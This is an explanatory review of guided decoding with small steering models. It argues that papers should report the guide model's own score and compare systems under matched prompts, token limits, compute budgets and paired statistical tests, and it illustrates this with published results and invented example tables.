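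The earlier study of weak-to-strong search gives a score for one of the two guides, Tulu, which won 9.46% alone. All four steered models scored higher than that before any steering, so putting the score back changes none of the gains with Tulu. The researchers trained the other guide, a Llama-2-7b model, themselves and give no win rate for it. With that guide, Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 10.04% to 15.92%, but the guide is a tuned model of the same size and might have achieved some or all of this gain alone.

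The paper reports no guide-only score for the scorer, but it includes another useful control, the scorer without the small language models. With the Tulu setup, Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 27.50% with the scorer alone and 26.51% with the small models added, so they did not help there.

*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents TITA, a method for steering models that answer questions about images. Its guide is TinyLLaVA-1.5B, further trained on preference data. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether certain objects are in a picture, the guide raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 85.9 to 91.7. The guide could answer these questions itself, but the paper gives no score for it alone. A published score for TinyLLaVA-1.5B could not replace the missing one, because it would describe the model before the preference training.

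As the guide's weight increased, the score on MMVet, a broader test of image understanding, rose from 30.3 with no guidance to about 39 at a weight of 0.6 and then fell. This may mean the guide alone is worse than the combination, but the formula included the base model at every weight tested, so none of these scores is for the guide alone.

The table lists these papers with eleven others on steering by small language models.

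| Method | Researchers or paper | Guide's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated fine-tuning, 2023 | Mitchell and colleagues | Reported, as the zero point of a rescaled measure |
| CombLM, 2023 | Ormazabal and colleagues | Reported |
| Proxy tuning, 2024 | Liu, Han and colleagues | Reported |
| Weak-to-strong search, 2024 | Zhou and colleagues | Reported, but only in words for summaries |
| Nudging, 2024 | Fei and colleagues | Reported on eleven benchmarks, missing from the average ratings of open-ended replies |
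| Integrated value guidance, 2024 | Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Missing, but available elsewhere for one of two guides |
| Byte-level proxy tuning, 2025 | *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* | Reported |
| Black-box tuning, 2025 | Xie and colleagues | Reported |
| ThinkLogit, 2025 | Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues | Reported in the main table, missing for the 7B guide |
| RAST, 2025 | Ouyang and colleagues | Available in other rows for two guides and in other sources for the rest |
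| TITA, 2025 | Chen and colleagues | Missing |
| BlendIn, 2026 | Gan and colleagues | Reported |
| ALIGNBEAM, 2026 | Chawla and colleagues | Missing from the main results |

Nine of the thirteen papers report the score of the guide alone in their main tests, two give enough information to reconstruct at least some of the scores, and two omit them. The sample favours papers with usable guide scores, so the true share that report them is probably lower than nine in thirteen. Even the nine sometimes omit the score in secondary experiments, as ThinkLogit does for its larger guide.

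### Which claims need the guide's score?

A study of how far a large model can be moved can reasonably start from the base model. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to know whether reinforcement learning changes models of different sizes in similar ways. To test that, they need to show that a small model's changes move a large model towards what its own training would have produced. Some of their evidence doesn't involve the guide, so the guide's own score doesn't affect it. In 50 solutions written by the directly tuned 32B model, the untuned 32B model's first choice for the next token matched 95.2% of the time. This supports their view that training altered relatively few choices.

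The guide's own score does not affect the claims that steering improved the base model and that a combination came close to direct tuning. On MATH500, the 32B model with the 14B guide scored 80.7, against 81.3 for the directly tuned model. But a high recovery rate is weaker evidence that the training transferred. On AMC, the 14B model might have reasoned as it would after its own training, or it might mostly have followed the 7B guide. The scores fit the second explanation better, since the directly tuned 14B model scored 58.7, the guide 55.9 and the combination 56.1. With the 14B guide and the 32B base model, however, the combination scored 6.5 points above its guide, which is hard to explain by imitation.

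Claims about saving computing resources need a comparison with the guide alone when it could be deployed instead. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that their method, including training the small model, takes up to 50% less GPU memory than training the large model by reinforcement learning. That comparison is fair for someone who would otherwise train the large model, but using the guide alone requires the same small-scale training and avoids running the large model.

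The guide-only score is also needed to evaluate a claim about variety in the answers. Ouyang and colleagues drew several answers per problem and counted a success if any was correct. By this measure, the 32B combination equalled or beat the directly tuned 32B model on all six tests. They suggest that mixing the knowledge of several models makes the answers more diverse. They compared the combination with the base model and the directly tuned model, but not with repeated answers from the 14B guide. If the guide alone did as well with the same number of attempts, the mixture would not be needed to explain the result.

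## How should the guide-only baseline be run?

Running the guide alone takes little computing, but a badly run guide is as misleading a baseline as an untuned model that rambles. An unsuitable prompt or a short length limit can lower the guide's score by more than the large model adds. The guide should be run as carefully as the combination, and the remaining difference between their scores should be too large to be due to chance.

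### The guide's own settings

A tuned model expects its input in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's message from the reply. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested nine small reasoning models on competition mathematics. The models did best with their own template and a prompt written for mathematics. Leaving out the template lowered their scores, especially for instruction-tuned models, though some pretrained models may do better without one. Using the same prompt for every system can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

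Sampling settings also affect accuracy. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token, and top-p excludes the least likely tokens. In the same tests, changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning both for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests.

Guided decoding usually adds a setting, such as a weight or a threshold. If researchers try five weights and report the best, the guide alone should get five tries as well, and they should make all these choices using questions outside the test. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues kept ThinkLogit's weight at 1 in all their main experiments. Zhu and colleagues chose their settings on separate validation questions and then kept those settings fixed. Fei and colleagues used the nudging thresholds that gave the best results for each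 model family, which may slightly favour nudging, though scores changed little between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5.

In proxy tuning, replacing the base model with the untuned partner and setting the weight to 1 makes the formula return the guide's predictions exactly, so the combination's own code can produce a guide-only score. In nudging, a threshold above 1 has the same effect. If the guide scores higher when run in its usual way, the difference is due to the shared prompt and settings. The score from the shared code is the right control for measuring what the large model contributes, while the higher of the two scores is the right baseline for choosing a system to use.

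Both systems should also run on the same machines and with the same evaluation software. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran identical tests on five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Changing only the evaluation software lowered another 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.2 to 17.7. Many of the gains over the guide in earlier sections are smaller than these differences.

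### Length limits

The guide, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, scored 16.2 on AIME 2024 under ThinkLogit's limit of 8,192 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced the model, reports 28.9 on the same test. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, that evaluation allowed 32,768 tokens, and they measured 28.7 with the same limit.

The table adds three more of the ThinkLogit tests. The longer-limit scores for AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond come from DeepSeek, and the other two come from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

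| Test | Guide, 8,192 tokens | Combination, 8,192 tokens | Guide, longer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 28.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 22.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 71.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 41.8 | 33.8 |

On the three mathematics tests, the guide alone with a longer length limit outscored the combination with a shorter one. The AMC figure is the least certain, because *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the web page of another small model, reports only 62.9 for this guide. On the GPQA science questions, the combination still scored 8 points higher than the guide did with the longer limit.

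The combination also writes long solutions, so it would probably improve with the longer limit too. These figures therefore don't show that the guide would score higher if both had that limit. The directly tuned 32B model rose from 45.8 under the ThinkLogit limit to 72.6 in DeepSeek's test, a gain of 26.8 points compared with the guide's 12.7. The combination would need to gain 6.4 points on AIME 2024 to match the guide's 28.9.

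A longer token limit won't fix every answer, though. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues describe failures in which the combination kept repeating the same derivation, or worked through a game position by position until it ran out of tokens. The untuned base model has less to gain from a longer limit, since it seldom checks its work or backtracks. Raising the limit would therefore probably increase the combination's gain over the base model, but its gain over the guide could rise or fall.

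Other evidence suggests that 8,192 tokens is tight for this kind of model. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) reports that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lose substantial accuracy when the token limit is too short. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B wrote about 18,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2024, more than twice the ThinkLogit limit.

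The best remedy is to run every system at two or more token limits and report how many answers each limit cuts off. If that takes too much compute, the limit should at least be long enough for the guide to finish most of its answers. The guide's extra tokens take little compute. ThinkLogit runs 35 billion parameters for each token, counting the untuned partner, while the guide alone runs 1.5 billion. Even if the guide used all 32,768 tokens and ThinkLogit only 8,192, the guide's parameters multiplied by its tokens would come to about a sixth of ThinkLogit's total.

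### Equal computation

The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used. Proxy tuning a 70B model with two 7B models uses 84 billion parameters per token, 12 times as many as the guide alone. With the compute the combination needs for one answer, the guide could therefore generate 12 of the same length. In the main ThinkLogit experiment, the guide could generate 23.

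The simplest way to use extra answers is a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer. DeepSeek tested this on AIME 2024 with 64 answers per problem:

| Model | One answer | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 80.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 |

With voting, the 7B model did better than a single answer from the 32B model and as well as the 32B model with voting. Voting over 64 answers raised the score of the 1.5B model, ThinkLogit's guide, by almost 24 points, from 28.9 to 52.7. But 64 answers use about 2.7 times the computation of one ThinkLogit answer of the same length. With the same computation, the 1.5B model could produce about 23 answers, and its score would probably fall between 28.9 and 52.7.

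GPT-4o gained only 4.1 points from voting, so a large benefit isn't guaranteed. Voting helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and spreads its errors over many different answers, the vote will usually be correct. If half its attempts end in the same wrong answer, the vote will usually be wrong, and more attempts will make that more likely.

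Voting should also be an option for the combination, since a user with a larger budget could draw several answers from it. A fair test gives each system the same budget, lets it use that budget in the best way available, and repeats the comparison at a few budgets. At a budget of 24 guide answers, for example, the 70B combination could write two, too few for a useful vote.

Studies sometimes report pass@k instead, which counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is correct. Achieving that score in practice requires a way to recognise the correct answer. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues found that on AIME 2025, the combination with four answers beat the base model with sixteen, which they describe as a fourfold gain in sample efficiency. But the guide alone had almost the same single-answer score as the combination on that test, so a claim about efficiency should use the guide's curve, which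 they also plot, as the baseline.

Voting doesn't work for essays or advice, where no two replies are the same, but a reward model trained to score replies can pick the best of several. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis include this kind of baseline in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*. Their method combines a large model, drafts from a small one and a reward model. On mathematics and science tests, it was more accurate than using the reward model to choose among the small model's answers, and in some settings it also beat choosing among the large model's answers. This is evidence that a large model can add something that extra samples don't, although the comparison is fair only if the small model draws enough samples to use the same amount of computation. If one system uses a reward model, the others should too, and the reward model's parameters should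 be included in the parameter count.

Parameter counts predict speed only roughly. ThinkLogit produced 7.6 tokens per second, compared with 10.1 for the 32B base model alone, which its developers attribute to a prototype that ran the three models one after another. Fei and colleagues timed nudging at 286 seconds and proxy tuning at 5,330 seconds on 100 GSM8K problems, using simple implementations that did not reuse earlier computation. With reuse, nudging ran at 87% of the base model's speed. A study should therefore report measured time alongside parameter counts, and include the guide alone in the same table.

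### The best other small model

Someone who decides against guided decoding can use any small model, including one better than the guide. This matters most when the guide and the base model come from different families. For example, when Fei and colleagues used Llama and OLMo models to guide Gemma-2-27b, the best small alternative was Gemma-2-2b-it, from the base model's own family, which scored 63.8 on GSM8K and 57.5 on MMLU.

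| Guide for Gemma-2-27b | Test | Guide | Combination | Gain over the guide | Gain over Gemma-2-2b-it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | GSM8K | 25.5 | 65.3 | +39.8 | +1.5 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | MMLU | 40.9 | 67.0 | +26.1 | +9.5 |
| OLMo-7b-it | GSM8K | 14.1 | 43.3 | +29.2 | −20.5 |
| OLMo-7b-it | MMLU | 49.8 | 64.4 | +14.6 | +6.9 |

On GSM8K, the large gain with the Llama guide nearly disappears. The 1.5-point difference is about 15 questions in 1,000 and could easily be chance, and Gemma-2-2b-it has less than half as many parameters as the Llama guide alone. On MMLU, both combinations still beat Gemma-2-2b-it by a useful margin, which fits the earlier evidence that large base models contribute knowledge.

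Fei and colleagues wanted to show that an old guide can make a new base model usable before anyone has tuned a model from the new family. Gemma-2-2b-it would not exist yet in that situation, so their comparison with Llama-2-70b-chat, the best tuned model from the older family, suits their purpose. Once a small tuned model from the new family is available, it becomes the baseline that guided decoding needs to beat.

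In the ThinkLogit paper, DeepScaleR-1.5B alone similarly beat the 32B model combined with the original guide, by 7.5 points on AIME 2024 and 4.6 on AIME 2025 under the same token limit. On these two tests, switching to a better small model improved scores more than adding a large one. The paper doesn't test DeepScaleR as a guide for the untuned 32B model.

The researcher can use published scores to shortlist models, but not to fill in the results table. DeepScaleR is listed at 43.1 on AIME 2024 on its own page, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 37.0. The researcher should choose the best candidate using questions that are not in the test set, because the highest of ten noisy test scores is probably partly luck.

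### Paired tests

The combination and the guide should answer the same questions, and the analysis should compare them question by question. Only questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the two systems were equally good, each would win about half of these, so the test is whether the split is more uneven than coin tosses would produce.

Let b be the number of questions that only the combination gets right, c the number that only the guide gets right, and n the total. The combination's lead is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

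√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the lead. The table applies this to a lead of two percentage points, using invented counts. The last column is the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, between two equally good systems.

| Questions | Only the combination right | Only the guide right | Lead, with 95% interval | Probability by chance |
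|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22 | 18 | 2.0 ± 6.2 | 64% |
| 200 | 7 | 3 | 2.0 ± 3.1 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 110 | 90 | 2.0 ± 2.8 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 35 | 15 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 0.7% |

A two-point lead on 200 questions is only four questions, which is weak evidence even if the systems rarely disagree. On 1,000 questions, the same lead is convincing only if the systems disagree on few questions. Treating the two runs as independent samples, as was necessary in earlier sections, gives a margin of error of about ±4.4 points on the difference for 1,000 questions when both systems score near 50%. Pairing the results by question can narrow that margin a great deal without extra runs.

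Readers can't do this calculation from total scores, so researchers would need to publish which questions each system answered correctly. This matters most for small tests, such as the 100-question samples in the BlendIn study.

Random sampling adds a second source of noise. Across 20 runs of the same models, Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on AIME and AMC. They recommend at least ten runs for tests that small. Scores still vary when averaged over eight answers per problem. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* reports three such averages for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024, ranging from 42.9 to 47.5.

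When each system answers a question several times, the question is still the right unit of analysis. The researcher averages each system's scores on a question, takes the difference between the two averages, and calculates the margin of error from how much those differences vary between questions. More attempts reduce sampling noise, but AIME 2024 still has only 30 problems. Once each problem has about ten attempts, adding problems from other years helps more than adding attempts.

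### Which questions each model solves

A paired test shows whether the combination is better than the guide, but not how it gets its extra correct answers. For that, the researcher needs to sort the questions by which model solves them alone. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions and two possible combinations, each of which scores 60%:

| When run alone | Questions | Solved by combination A | Solved by combination B |
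|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 300 | 290 | 270 |
| Only the guide right | 250 | 230 | 180 |
| Only the base model right | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Neither right | 370 | 20 | 110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |

The guide alone scores 55% and the base model 38%. Combination A mostly solves questions that at least one of the two models already solves on its own. Combination B fails 100 questions that the guide solves on its own, but solves 110 that neither model does. Both combinations improve on the guide by the same amount, but B has more room to improve because it could recover the questions it loses.

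A router is a simpler way to use two models. It sends each question to one of them, which writes the whole answer. A perfect router would score 63% here, since 630 of the questions have a correct answer from at least one model. A small classifier trained on separate questions gives a more realistic score. The classifier takes little compute, and each question needs only one of the two models.

If a trained router does as well as the combination, the two models have complementary strengths, but mixing them token by token adds nothing. A combination can beat a perfect router only by solving questions that neither model solves alone, such as the cubic polynomial problem that the combination solved in the ThinkLogit paper. ThinkLogit's average gain of 5.0 points over the stronger model on each benchmark is also its gain over a router that picks one model per benchmark, but a router that chooses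 for each question would be harder to beat.

Some of the apparent complementarity between the guide and the base model will be due to chance, because a guide that fails a problem once may solve it on the next attempt. The number of questions that only the combination solves should therefore be compared with the number that the guide solves on a second run but not on the first. The table will also understate what the base model can do if it fails because it ignores the question. A few worked examples in its prompt may correct that.

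### Guides that cannot write answers

The 4-million-parameter helper in TUSA, the method from Zhu and colleagues, has no guide-only score because it can only accept or reject tokens. It also can't run without the large model, because its input is that model's internal state at the current token.

The question then becomes whether the helper's judgements cause the improvement, not whether the helper could replace the large model. TUSA uses the helper only when the helper's confidence is high and the token is informative, so it usually doesn't check words such as "the". Zhu and colleagues compared TUSA with three useful controls: the large model without the helper, the same helper checking every token, and the helper checking random tokens as often as TUSA does.

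The score is the share of replies that were both more helpful and less harmful than the control's, minus the share that were worse on both counts. The table shows TUSA's lead on three sets of safety prompts, averaged over five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The first two rows are computed from the paper's results for each model.

| Control | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
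|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 9.6 | 11.3 | 13.6 |
| Helper at every token | 6.9 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Helper at random tokens | 7.9 | 12.2 | 6.0 |

The random control is the most informative here because it keeps the helper and the amount of intervention the same, so TUSA's lead over it must come from choosing better places to intervene. On BeaverTails, TUSA's lead over random intervention is about as large as its lead over no intervention, which suggests that random checks did little good there. Some leads are small, such as Llama-3.1-8B's lead of 2.5 points over the random control on SafeRLHF, which is about five of 199 prompts.

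Another useful control would be to have the large model write several complete replies and choose one using the helper's average acceptance score. This would show whether the helper needs to intervene during writing. The comparison should also include a small safety-tuned chat model, because a user could deploy it instead.

The same approach works for reward models and other guides that only score text. A scorer can't generate answers alone, but it can select among answers from a small model, as in the baseline Geuter and colleagues used. If the small model does as well as the large model when both use the same scorer, the large model isn't needed.

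### A model results table

The table below is an example of a full report for proxy tuning, with invented numbers. It uses combination A from the overlap example, and all systems answer the same 1,000 questions. The last column is the combination's lead over each system, with a 95% interval from the paired calculation. The guide's 12 answers take as much compute as one answer from the combination if all the answers are the same length. A real report would also include the measured running time.

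In this case, the large model clearly helps, because the combination beats a single answer from the guide by 5 points. But a vote over 12 guide answers does about as well with the same computation, and the combination's lead over the trained router is within the margin of error. A user with this compute budget would have little reason to run the combination unless the task has no single final answer to vote on.

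| System | Parameters per token | Answers per question | Cut off by the limit | Score | Combination's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with worked examples | 70B | 1 | 1% | 38.0 | +22.0 ± 3.0 |
| Guide, best settings | 7B | 1 | 3% | 55.0 | +5.0 ± 2.0 |
| Guide, majority vote | 7B | 12 | 3% | 61.0 | −1.0 ± 2.2 |
| Best other small tuned model | 7B | 1 | 2% | 57.0 | +3.0 ± 2.8 |
| Trained router | 7B or 70B | 1 | 2% | 58.0 | +2.0 ± 2.1 |
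| Combination | 84B | 1 | 3% | 60.0 | – |
| Directly tuned large model | 70B | 1 | 2% | 68.0 | −8.0 ± 2.7 |
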